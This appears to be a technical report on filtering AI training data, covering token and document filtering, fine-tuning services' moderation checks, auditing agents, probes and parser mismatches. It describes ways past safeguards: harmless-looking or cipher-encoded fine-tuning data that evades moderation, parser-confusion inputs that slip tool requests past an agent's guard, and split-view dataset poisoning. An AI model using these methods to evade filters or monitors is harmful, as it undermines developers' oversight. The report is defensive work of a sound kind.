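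Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with masking needed about twice as much text as the one trained with document filtering, and the model trained with removal needed nearly nine times as much. Masking and removal excluded the same flagged tokens from the loss, so the roughly fourfold difference between them came from masking leaving those tokens in the context. The masked model may have needed less text partly because it had already learned to process medical words as input.

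The two methods also differed when the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The masked model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

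Developers don't always need token-level labels to build a token-level filter. Rathi and Radford also trained classifiers by giving every token the label of its sentence or document. These classifiers were only slightly worse at recognizing medical tokens, and the resulting filters still worked, though they fell further behind as model size increased. This approach is useful for subjects where no convenient set of features exists.

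Other choices had larger effects. Adding even a few errors to the labels made filtering considerably less effective. Starting the filter after 40% of training reduced its effect about tenfold, so later filtering can't make up for content missed early in training.

The study has several limits. Medical knowledge may be easier to separate from other subjects than knowledge that is dangerous only in some uses. The filter targets tokens about medicine, but a model may also gain medical ability from text that doesn't look medical. The largest model tested is small by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that a much more capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. The trend toward larger slowdowns could then reverse.

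Token filtering may also require developers to transfer labels between tokenizers, which isn't necessary with document filters such as the one O'Brien and colleagues built for biology.

### Content that the classifier misses

A model can still learn from text that a filter misses. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested whether a developer could also train the model against the unwanted subject. It again used medicine as the stand-in for that subject and FineWeb-Edu as the source, so it also provides a separate test of token filtering.

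They first removed the most medical documents, which accounted for 20% of the tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one suppression step, which updated the model's weights to raise its loss on some of the most medical documents from the removed set. The same run therefore trained the model to predict ordinary text while making it worse at predicting medical text.

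The researchers then measured how much medical text it took to undo each method. The table shows how many million tokens of research papers from PubMed, a medical database, each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
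| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Undoing token filtering, in the removal variant, took 1.26 to 2.16 times as much text as undoing document filtering. This confirms that token filtering is harder to undo, but the factor is far smaller than the nearly nine that Rathi and Radford found. Their largest model was bigger, and the two studies set up their filters and fine-tuning differently, so the gap doesn't show that either result is wrong, but it suggests that developers shouldn't expect a particular factor in their own systems.

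Suppression needed 3.05 to 20.36 times as much text as document filtering alone. At the largest size, it also damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text less than token filtering did. But its advantage over token filtering was less durable on medical questions. When the researchers continued fine-tuning the two largest models, the two methods ended up at about the same level.

A medical document that the filter misses stays in the ordinary training data instead of entering the suppression set. Suppression can then help only if its effect extends beyond the documents it uses. Glarou and Jaggi found that it does to some extent, since the models also became worse at predicting PubMed papers and the answers to medical exam questions, neither of which had been used for suppression. The researchers didn't vary the classifier's quality, so the study doesn't show how many missed documents suppression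 could offset.

The same reasoning applies to text that a filter misses because it reads a file differently from the trainer. Suppression might weaken what the model learns from such text if it resembles the documents the filter caught, but would probably do little for a topic the filter missed completely. False alarms also do more damage under suppression. An ordinary filter only discards a harmless document flagged by mistake, but suppression may train the model to be worse at predicting it.

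Suppressing only the medical tokens worked no better than suppressing whole documents. In models with 113 million parameters, undoing whole-document suppression took 3.05 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. For two versions that suppressed only the medical tokens, it took 2.43 and 2.94 times as much. The documents in the suppression set were already highly medical, so selecting tokens within them could add little, and errors in the token labels may have weakened the effect. Glarou and Jaggi expect token-level selection to become more useful if developers suppress a wider range of mixed documents.

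Small amounts of text were enough to make every method fail. Even after suppression, the largest model needed only 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, or 0.010% of the amount used in pretraining, to match the unfiltered model's predictions. The researchers pretrained each model only once and tested none with more than about 1 billion parameters.

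## What fine-tuning services check, and what sample-by-sample checks miss

A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data can check the uploaded file, the finished model, or both. OpenAI and Microsoft check both. The file check works only if it reads the data as the trainer does, so any of the mismatches described so far could weaken it. Testing the finished model means checking its answers, which can reveal the effect of a passage that the file check never read.

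### The order of checks at OpenAI and Microsoft

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it announced that training data would pass through its Moderation API and a second moderation system powered by GPT-4. The Moderation API is a classifier that developers can also use for free on their own text.

Job logs show that OpenAI's service evaluates a fine-tuned model after training it and before enabling it for use. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a forum thread from February 2026, a developer posted a log in which the service validated the files in seven seconds, queued the job and trained for about 47 minutes before it started to evaluate the new model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, reproduce a log in which the evaluation took 13 minutes and the service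 then enabled the model.

The evaluation covers 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass threshold, which OpenAI's guide doesn't give. If too many tested answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. In the February 2026 case, training succeeded but the evaluation stopped three times with an internal error, and the service then failed the whole job. This means the evaluation fails closed, so a model that can't be evaluated isn't deployed.

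Microsoft follows the same order. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, the service screens the data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and checks for the same four kinds of harm. If harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have their own content filter elsewhere on the platform. They don't pay for a job that fails either check.

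Other providers also run classifiers on training data and reject datasets with too much flagged content, according to a general description in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). A service that takes token numbers, such as Thinking Machines', would first have to decode them into text.

### Who can still fine-tune

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On May 7, 2026, it told developers that organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. From July 2, it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to create fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Their finished models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, so a model that wrongly passed the checks could stay in use after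 the platform closes.

Microsoft extended fine-tuning support for gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, according to a post on its product blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Existing customers could train these two models until at least the end of September 2026 and run the fine-tuned versions until March 31, 2027. For the GPT-4.1 models, training ends when Microsoft retires the base model, and customers can run their fine-tuned versions for another year. A Microsoft schedule lists October 14, 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 models, so training on them has ended unless the company moved the date.

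### Files that pass one filter and fail another

Developers often run their data through OpenAI's public Moderation API before they upload it, and several have reported that OpenAI rejected the file anyway. In the forum thread *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, one developer removed the 17 of 900 samples that the API had flagged as harmful, but the remaining file still failed. Another removed every sample with at least one flagged category, which left 6% of the data, and that file failed too. A third developer had solved the problem with the same step. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a developer in healthcare reported that the file check flagged names and Google search results that the API had passed.

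Microsoft's customers can run into a similar disagreement. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a developer filtered conversations with OpenAI's moderation API, and Microsoft's fine-tuning service then rejected the ones that passed.

These reports are anecdotal, and developers whose files pass have little reason to post. They suggest that two filters can give different results for the same file. But the developers couldn't see what text the internal filter had received, so they couldn't tell whether it had received different text or classified the same text differently.

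The simplest explanation is in the 2023 announcement. If a file has to satisfy both the Moderation API and the GPT-4 system, passing the API alone isn't enough. The internal checks may also cover different categories from the API. OpenAI publishes the categories for its finished-model test, and *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists those of the public classifier. Each list has 13 categories, but only nine appear in both.

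| Categories | Finished-model test | Public classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, hate/threatening, harassment/threatening, illicit, self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions, sexual, sexual/minors, violence | yes | yes |
| Advice, propaganda, sensitive, highly-sensitive | yes | no |
| Harassment, illicit/violent, self-harm, violence/graphic | no | yes |

If the file check uses categories like those of the finished-model test, it could reject sensitive personal data that the public classifier has no category for. That might explain the healthcare developer's trouble with names.

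Even two classifiers with the same categories would disagree on some samples, because both make mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, the public classifier's area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

The decision about a whole file can also differ from the verdicts on its samples. OpenAI's complaint about "too many examples" implies that some number of violations is acceptable. The full message, in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, gives another possible reason, that the file "attempts to create model outputs that violate" the policies. This sounds like a judgment about the file's purpose, which the Moderation API doesn't make.

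The checks may also depend on the target model. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reported that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but blocked it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The developer had tested the data with the public classifier at an extremely strict threshold of 0.001, and it had flagged nothing. Checks also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a model failed the finished-model test although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

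None of these causes is a reading mismatch, but some of the developers' own scripts could have introduced one. The script in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* joined the text of every message's content field with spaces, which removed the roles and would also have left out tool calls stored in another field. In the other thread, a developer training on images used a script that checked only the first item of the first message in each record, so it would not have checked any later image. With scripts like these, the developer and OpenAI could get different results from the same classifier.

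Developers in these threads asked OpenAI to identify the rejected samples. The error message Ayala quoted from Microsoft's service gave line numbers. Showing the text the filter judged would reveal a reading mismatch directly, but precise feedback would also help someone looking for gaps in the filter.

### Effects that no single sample shows

A filter can read every token correctly and still miss what a dataset will teach. Suppose a filter $f$ judges each sample $x_i$ separately, and a rule $g$ combines the verdicts into a decision about the dataset $D$:

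$$\text{decision}(D) = g\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots, f(x_n)\big)$$

If the samples in two datasets get the same verdicts, a sample-by-sample filter always makes the same decision about both datasets. For example, a filter might check two collections of 500 recipes, one where every recipe uses butter and one where half use butter and half use oil. It finds nothing wrong with any recipe, so it accepts both collections. But a model trained on the first will probably learn to put butter in everything, and one trained on the second won't.

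Changing the parser, the tokenizer or the length limit wouldn't reveal this difference. Scoring each response in small groups of tokens wouldn't either, because each score would still cover only one sample. A program could find the pattern by counting ingredients across all the samples, but someone would have to know that butter mattered.

People can exploit this limit. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, showed that harmless-looking data could introduce harmful behavior without OpenAI's fine-tuning service detecting it.

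Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on research with Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM, reports that fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples was enough to override many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. This cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. A good file check could catch such examples, but fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat on popular datasets with no harmful content, the models also answered more harmful requests, though the effect was smaller.

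### Safety loss after ordinary fine-tuning

Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, tested how consistent this effect is. They used two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and versions of two common instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that each had 14,624 question-answer pairs and no safety-related questions. They made five passes over the data, saved the model after each pass, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and counted how many each one fulfilled.

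In every combination of model and dataset, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes over Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Fraser and colleagues then kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written. After training on these, the model fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than after training on the original answers, and one pass over the Dolly version made it safer than it was before training. They conclude that the damage comes mainly from content that is new to the model, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning. If so, the risk depends on how the data differs from what the model would have written, which a filter can't judge from the data alone.

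The cause of the increase is less certain because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to their base versions. If the experiments used the base versions, some of the increase may have come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind, rather than from losing safety training. In either case, harmless data changed how the models responded to unsafe requests.

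GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became safer on average after the researchers fine-tuned it on Alpaca through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during training or when the model is in use. The finished-model test is unlikely to explain the improvement, since it passes or blocks a model without changing it. However, the fine-tuned model occasionally produced hateful or threatening text, which the researchers had not observed from the original.

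The variation between seeds also matters for services that use fixed thresholds. Suppose a service tests a model with 100 prompts in each of 13 categories and blocks it if more than five answers in any category are harmful. A model with a true failure rate of 4% is under the limit everywhere, but it would still exceed five failures in a given category about 21% of the time. If the categories are independent, it would pass all 13 only

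$$(1-0.212)^{13} \approx 4.5\%$$

of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model near a threshold could fail one day and pass the next without any change to the data or the test.

### Auditing the dataset and the model together

Testing the finished model can detect effects that arise across samples, but only if the test includes the right prompts. A model that behaves well on standard safety prompts may still behave badly on prompts that resemble its training data. For this reason, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an auditor that uses the training data to choose its test prompts (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*).

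The auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It can open individual samples or request a summary of the entire dataset, ask both models the same question, and run a standard test of 330 harmful prompts. It can also adapt that test to patterns it has found in the data. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

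The researchers tested the auditor on eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, all made from GPT models through OpenAI's service. The harmful datasets had passed ordinary content moderation. With each set of tools, the auditor examined every fine-tune 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful fine-tunes and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows how often the auditor detected a harmful fine-tune when the score threshold allowed a given rate of false alarms.

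| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, both models and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, with summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test performed poorly by itself, which suggests that a provider shouldn't rely only on fixed prompts. Adapting the test to the data helped a lot. Summaries were useful when a large dataset contained only a few harmful samples, because the auditor could easily miss them by opening samples one at a time.

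The 56.2% detection rate is fragile. The 1% false-alarm rate allowed one false alarm in 100 harmless audits, and allowing none would have reduced detection to 6.2%. When the auditor had every tool except Python, its detection rate was only 4.2% at the same false-alarm rate. Yet both versions had an AUROC of 0.811, the probability that a random harmful audit scores higher than a random harmless one, so they were equally good at ranking jobs overall. The 100 harmless audits also covered only five fine-tunes, far less variety than a provider would receive.

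Running several audits of the same job gave steadier results. In one experiment, a lead auditor reviewed ten separate audits of a job before scoring it. With access to only the dataset and the two models, this setup detected 49.4% of the harmful jobs without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same access.

Some false alarms had a real basis. The auditor sometimes gave a high score to a harmless fine-tune in Kashmiri because the model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Its answers weren't very useful, but a provider would still have to decide whether to block such a model even though the customer had done nothing wrong.

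Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be too high for a large service. If 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful, an auditor with the headline rates would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 harmless ones. Only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be harmful, so the provider would need a further review before rejecting anyone.

Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often evade the auditor. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a more sophisticated adversary might succeed. The auditor had the most trouble with a dataset whose samples showed no sign of the trait they taught.

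### Encoded data and the CIFR benchmark

Encoded data is a special case because the filter may receive the right characters but be unable to decode them, while a fine-tuned model that has learned the encoding can. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced a benchmark called CIFR to compare defenses against attacks that exploit this gap. It has six harmless fine-tunes and seven harmful ones that use encoded text, all based on Llama 3.1 70B.

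The researchers compared four monitors: OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate language model told to watch for encoded messages, the fine-tuned model itself judging its own input, and a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity instead of on text. The table gives each monitor's accuracy range across seven sets of encoded harmful requests and seven sets from the harmless fine-tunes.

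| Monitor | Encoded harmful requests | Harmless fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation API | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Separate language model | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

The Moderation API detected almost none of the encoded requests. The fine-tuned model did much better because it had learned the encodings, but whoever supplied its training data could also have trained it to give false verdicts. The probe uses the fine-tuned model's internal activity instead of its verdicts, so it benefits from what the model has learned without decoding the text itself.

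The probe's training data included only four of the seven encodings, but the probe still recognized 96.8% to 99.5% of the requests that used the other three. It needed some encoded text in its training data, since a probe trained only on plain text performed poorly on unfamiliar encodings. The researchers didn't test it against people who knew about the probe and tried to evade it.

These results concern requests to a finished model, so the probe is mainly for monitoring models in use. A provider that relied on the probe alone could discover a problem only after deploying the model.

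### Looking for traces inside the model

Newer methods inspect the finished model's internals before deployment. *CANARY* (2026) describes one that looks for traces of harmful fine-tuning in a model's hidden states, the values it computes as it processes text. The method needs no labeled examples. The paper argues that tests of a model's answers can miss harmful fine-tuning when only 1% to 5% of the training data is harmful, because the harmful behavior doesn't yet appear in ordinary output.

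*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with the changes in a bank of reference models. The method distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tunes with an AUROC of 0.995 when 5% of the training objective was harmful, and 1.000 when 10% was.

The researchers also compared models trained on the same prompts in the same order. The training data differed only in whether the target answers complied with harmful requests or refused them. The AUROC at 5% was 0.998, so the method detected what the model had learned to do, not just the presence of harmful topics in the data.

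This is far above the auditing agent's 0.811, but the tasks were different. The auditing agent was tested on datasets that had passed content moderation. The main tests of the weight method used openly harmful requests and answers, many of which a file check could have caught. A fairer comparison would run both methods on the same fine-tunes, including ones whose samples all look harmless.

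## Making the two readings agree, and checking that they do

Developers have five main ways to make sure a filter checks what the model will train on. From weakest to strongest, they can exclude data that causes errors in the filter, reject ambiguous input, convert data to a canonical form, use the same parser for filtering and training, or filter the trainer's final batches. The stronger remedies cover more of the steps between the file and the weights, but they also tie the filter more closely to one training setup.

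### Failing closed on errors

A pipeline that fails closed trains only on records that the filter has finished checking and approved. This rule would have stopped the archives that crashed PickleScan. It is easy to build, but the developer loses any harmless records that the filter can't process, and the rule doesn't catch records that the filter misreads without raising an error.

Careless storage of verdicts can also defeat the rule. *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (Brömme, 2026) describes a fault in which one stored value has two meanings, often because a default value is also a valid one. In a 2021 incident on the cryptocurrency network Polygon, a function returned address zero for an invalid signature, and the calling program treated zero as an ordinary address. Polygon's operators considered a missing balance check the main cause of the loss, but the double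 meaning contributed. A filter's database would have the same fault if a harm score of 0 could mean "harmless" or "never scored". A separate field for the verdict, with no default value, prevents this.

### Rejecting ambiguous input

Failing closed works better if the parser reports an error whenever another program might read the input differently. *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (2024) states the LangSec rule for network packets, which is that a program must parse all of an input before it starts to interpret any of it. In a training pipeline, this rule would require the parser to accept the complete record before passing on the first message.

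The Python installer uv broke this rule. According to a security advisory on GitHub, uv unpacked remote ZIP archives as they arrived, without comparing the entries with the archive's directory, so it could extract different files than other installers did from the same archive. PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, then began to reject archives with ambiguous features, such as duplicate filenames, data after the end of the archive, or a directory that doesn't match the contents. It announced the change in *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025), and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw through its repository. A forum post, *PyPI is preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers*, predicted that a small number of projects would have to change how they build their packages.

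A proof supports this approach for web requests. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) shows that if a request uses only one method to mark its end, every parser in the paper's model finds the same boundary. A server that rejects every request using both methods therefore prevents the disagreement, even without knowing which parsers come later. The proof covers only parsers that handle each method correctly when it occurs alone. To get a similar guarantee for a chat format, a developer would have to find and ban every feature that permits two readings.

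The usual objection to strict rules is that they reject legitimate data. Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) raise it about signed PDFs in *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*. Rejecting every file changed after signing would be effective but "possibly too harsh", because people may need to fill in a form after its approval. The researchers also found that developers had hardly adopted LangSec. Its parsers add code and running time, though Ali and colleagues expect the overhead to be small in a large program.

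The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, where customers can correct a rejected file, than for a web crawl. The owner of an old web page will probably never learn that a filter rejected it, so strict rules would permanently exclude some pages. They could also skew the dataset against older sites or languages with poor software support. For crawled data, repairing each document once is often better than rejecting it.

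### Canonical forms

A converter repairs data safely by reading each record once and writing it in a canonical form, which both the filter and the trainer then use. For JSON, a published scheme called JCS specifies details such as spacing and the order of names. *PCM* combines JCS with strict parsing and includes at least one test input for each of its rules about ambiguous input. One of these is the number 1e400, which some JSON software rejects and other software reads as infinity; PCM always treats it as an error.

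Brömme defines a canonical form with two functions. The encoder $\text{enc}$ writes an object as a code, and the decoder $\text{dec}$ reads a code as an object. The form is canonical if, for every object $x$,

$$\text{dec}^{-1}(\{x\}) = \{\text{enc}(x)\}.$$

The left side is the set of all codes that the decoder accepts as $x$, so the condition allows exactly one code for $x$. An encoder that always writes "1/2" is consistent, but the form isn't canonical if the decoder also accepts "2/4" as the same number. The reader therefore has to reject other spellings, even if the converter never produces them. In a training pipeline, this check would also catch a file that someone added without running the converter.

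Whether two pieces of data count as the same depends on the application. Two chat records that list the same fields in a different order are equivalent for training, so a converter can safely sort the fields. But it shouldn't treat "2³" and "23" as the same text, even though one common form of Unicode normalization converts the first to the second. A sensible rule is to standardize the structure of a record and leave the message text unchanged.

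Conversion can't recover what the author meant, so if a record has two content fields, the converter must choose one or reject the record. The filter also has to read the converted values. JSON software often stores é as a numeric code, so a keyword search of the raw file could miss "café" even if the trainer reads the word correctly.

### One shared parser

A canonical file still goes through two parsers, and either may have bugs. A shared parser reads each record once and passes the result to both the filter and the trainer. A bug in this parser may distort the data, but the filter still checks the same distorted text that the model trains on.

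Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, compared this remedy with weaker ones in AI agents. An agent writes a request in JSON to use a tool. One program, the guard, decides whether to allow the request, and another carries it out. If their parsers read the JSON differently, the second program can carry out a request that the guard did not approve. The researchers tried 7,412 crafted inputs on each defense. The first three rows of the table cover one pair of parsers, and the last covers six pairs.

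| Defense | Inputs that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 361 |
| Guard validates the request against a schema | 352 |
| Guard parses once but forwards the original bytes | 361 |
| Both programs use one shared parse | 0 |

Validating the input and then forwarding the original bytes failed because the second program still parsed them for itself. The same would happen if a filter carefully parsed a JSONL file and the trainer then opened the original. On a smaller set of inputs, the researchers also tested a guard that used two parsers and rejected anything they read differently, but it could not catch an input that both parsers read the same way.

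The shared parse blocked none of 1,120 harmless requests. It removed every field outside the approved schema and, when the two programs ran separately, attached a cryptographic seal to the parsed request. Without these measures, some inputs got through again. The researchers designed both the inputs and the defense, so zero failures doesn't guarantee that the defense will stop other inputs.

Removing unknown fields also helps with training data, because a field the filter ignores then can't reach the trainer. In Farrow's interview, Bratus recommends a related principle from functional programming: "Make illegal state unrepresentable." If the data type for a message holds only one content value, later programs can't read different ones.

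Sharing a parser is harder when the filter and trainer come from different companies or use different programming languages. Ali and colleagues suggest generating all the parsers from one grammar, or building them from small components that make the code resemble the grammar. People can then compare the versions by eye. Repairing existing parsers one mismatch at a time is less reliable. When one official library for connecting agents to tools switched parsers to fix a mismatch, the new parser introduced another.

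### Filtering the trainer's final batches

A shared parser can't prevent differences that arise after parsing, when the pipeline applies its template, length limit and loss mask. To cover these steps, the developer can run the training pipeline with its real settings, stop before the first weight update, and filter the resulting batches. Software decodes the token numbers into text, labels the special tokens, and marks the tokens that have a mask of 1.

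For the mole-rat chat, the filter would receive the same 100 tokens as the model, with the 32 tokens of the final reply marked as the training target. If truncation had removed the reply, the filter wouldn't receive it either. The filter needs no separate rule for reasoning fields or default system messages, because the template has already included or omitted them.

The published support for this remedy is indirect. Ali and colleagues advise developers to check a program's internal inputs and outputs as well as data that arrives from outside. In one of their cases, a correctly formatted picture made some Android phones restart endlessly when people set it as the background. Checking the original file would have found nothing wrong, because the invalid values appeared only when the phone converted the picture to another color format.

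Filtering final batches takes more computation than filtering stored documents once, because a new template or length limit may require another pass. Developers can reduce the computation by rejecting obvious cases earlier and running the final check only on the remaining data.

Filtering is simpler before packing, after the template, truncation and mask have been applied to each example. If the filter rejects an example that is already in a packed sequence, removing it leaves a gap, and packing the data again gives the other examples new neighbors. Setting the example's mask to 0 leaves its text in the context. A developer who filters before packing still has to check that packing changed no tokens, and should ideally configure the trainer so that examples in the same sequence don't serve as context for one another.

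The filter still has its own prompt, and usually its own tokenizer and length limit. It can also misclassify text it received correctly, or miss a pattern that appears only across many examples.

### When the data changes after the check

A mismatch can also arise between two identical programs if they read the data at different times. Many image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, because hosting the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images, sometimes years after the maintainer collected the list.

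Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, named the deliberate use of this gap split-view poisoning. An attacker gains control of a listed address and changes its content after curation. Website names expire when their owners stop paying for them, so an attacker can sometimes buy them cheaply. In each of ten datasets, $1,000 would have been enough to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images. Earlier attacks on such datasets often needed only 0.01%. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind.

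A cryptographic hash can detect the change. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any sequence of bytes into a short number of fixed length, and finding two different sequences with the same number is practically impossible. When the maintainer first collects item $x_i$, they publish $h_i = H(x_i)$. A user who later downloads $x_i'$ keeps it only if

$$H(x_i') = h_i.$$

Only two of the ten datasets originally included hashes, and most download scripts for those two didn't check them. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six other datasets began including hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download tool.

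The check also discards images with harmless changes, because resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those had their original hash. A more tolerant hash would keep more images, but an attacker could design an image to match it. A developer who is allowed to store the data can avoid this loss by training on the same saved copy that the filter checked.

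Security agencies have adopted some of this advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from US and international agencies. The guidance recommends hash checks and regular re-scraping, according to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*. Each new scrape then needs to go through the filter again.

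Hashes don't help if the content was already bad when the maintainer recorded it. For example, a Wikipedia snapshot may capture vandalism before editors remove it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors reverse about 50% of such edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, and so suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted corrections before release.

### Binding a verdict to what the model receives

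A filter can use the same method to tie each verdict to exact bytes. It stores the record's hash with the verdict, and the trainer accepts the record only if the hash matches. This detects changes to the file, but the trainer can still read an unchanged file differently from the filter. Each archive in the uv case had one hash but could unpack into different files. A new chat template, length limit or loss mask also changes what the model learns without changing the hash of the stored record.

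One solution is to include the settings. If $x$ is the record and $c$ is a file that lists the parser version, template, tokenizer, length limit and mask rule, the filter can store its verdict under the key

$$k = H\big(H(x)\,\|\,H(c)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two hashes. Hashing each part first gives it a fixed length. Brömme warns that joining parts of variable length without a separator can produce the same bytes from different inputs, as "ab" with "c" and "a" with "bc" both give "abc".

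With this key, every change to the settings invalidates every verdict, even if most records come out the same. Hashing each example's final token numbers and mask is more precise. After an update, the developer can process the data again and rerun the filter only on the examples whose hashes have changed. If the update changed only how a few long documents are truncated, the filter would recheck a few examples instead of millions.

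### Running both readers on the same data

Differential testing can show whether any of these remedies worked. The developer runs the filter's reader and the training pipeline on the same corpus, without the classifier or any weight updates. Each program saves its output after its last change to the text, and a script compares the two outputs.

The table shows an audit of seven invented records. The script removed the template's markers and counted the tokens in both texts with the trainer's tokenizer. Where a cell has two values, the filter's comes first. Coverage is the share of the trainer's tokens that the filter would score, and the last column shows which part each program treats as the training target.

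| Record | Text | Tokens | Messages | Coverage | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about brewing tea | same | 80 / 80 | 2 / 2 | 100% | reply / reply |
| Soup recipe with two content fields | different | 118 / 118 | 2 / 2 | 8% | reply / reply |
| Beekeeping manual | shorter in filter | 1,200 / 20,000 | – | 6% | all / all |
| Note that contains "2³ = 8" | one character differs | 40 / 40 | – | 98% | all / all |
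| Gardening chat with a reasoning field | shorter in filter | 60 / 560 | 2 / 2 | 11% | reply / reasoning and reply |
| Request to proofread a help-desk transcript | same | 150 / 150 | 6 / 2 | 100% | last reply / last reply |
| Support chat with a weight of 0 on the first reply | same | 90 / 90 | 4 / 4 | 100% | both replies / second reply |

The two programs agree only on the tea chat. In the soup record, the filter used the first content field and the trainer used the second. Only the ten-token question is the same in both readings, but the two recipes happen to be the same length, so comparing token counts would have missed the difference. The manual exceeded the filter's length limit, normalization changed the note, and the filter didn't read the reasoning field in the gardening chat.

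The two readings of the proofreading request match except in the messages column, because the filter parsed labels in the pasted transcript as new turns. A real audit should also compare the order of the roles, since swapping two speakers would leave the number of messages unchanged. The readings of the support chat differ only in the target. The filter covered everything the model will learn from it, so the likely harm is a needless rejection.

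Checking a sample leaves more uncertainty than it may seem. If $n$ randomly chosen records all agree, the true rate of disagreement $p$ could still be as high as the value that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,$$

at 95% confidence, which is about $3/n$. A clean sample of 1,000 records is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 300,000 records in a dataset of 100 million. A random sample also says little about data that someone designed to be misread. Parsing and tokenizing are cheap compared with training, so it makes sense to compare every record.

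Disagreements also occur in data that nobody crafted to cause them. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that 558 of 4,693 tool definitions in actual use, about 12%, led different components to different arguments or verdicts. Developers should repeat the audit after every software update and keep a permanent set of difficult records, as PCM does with its test inputs.

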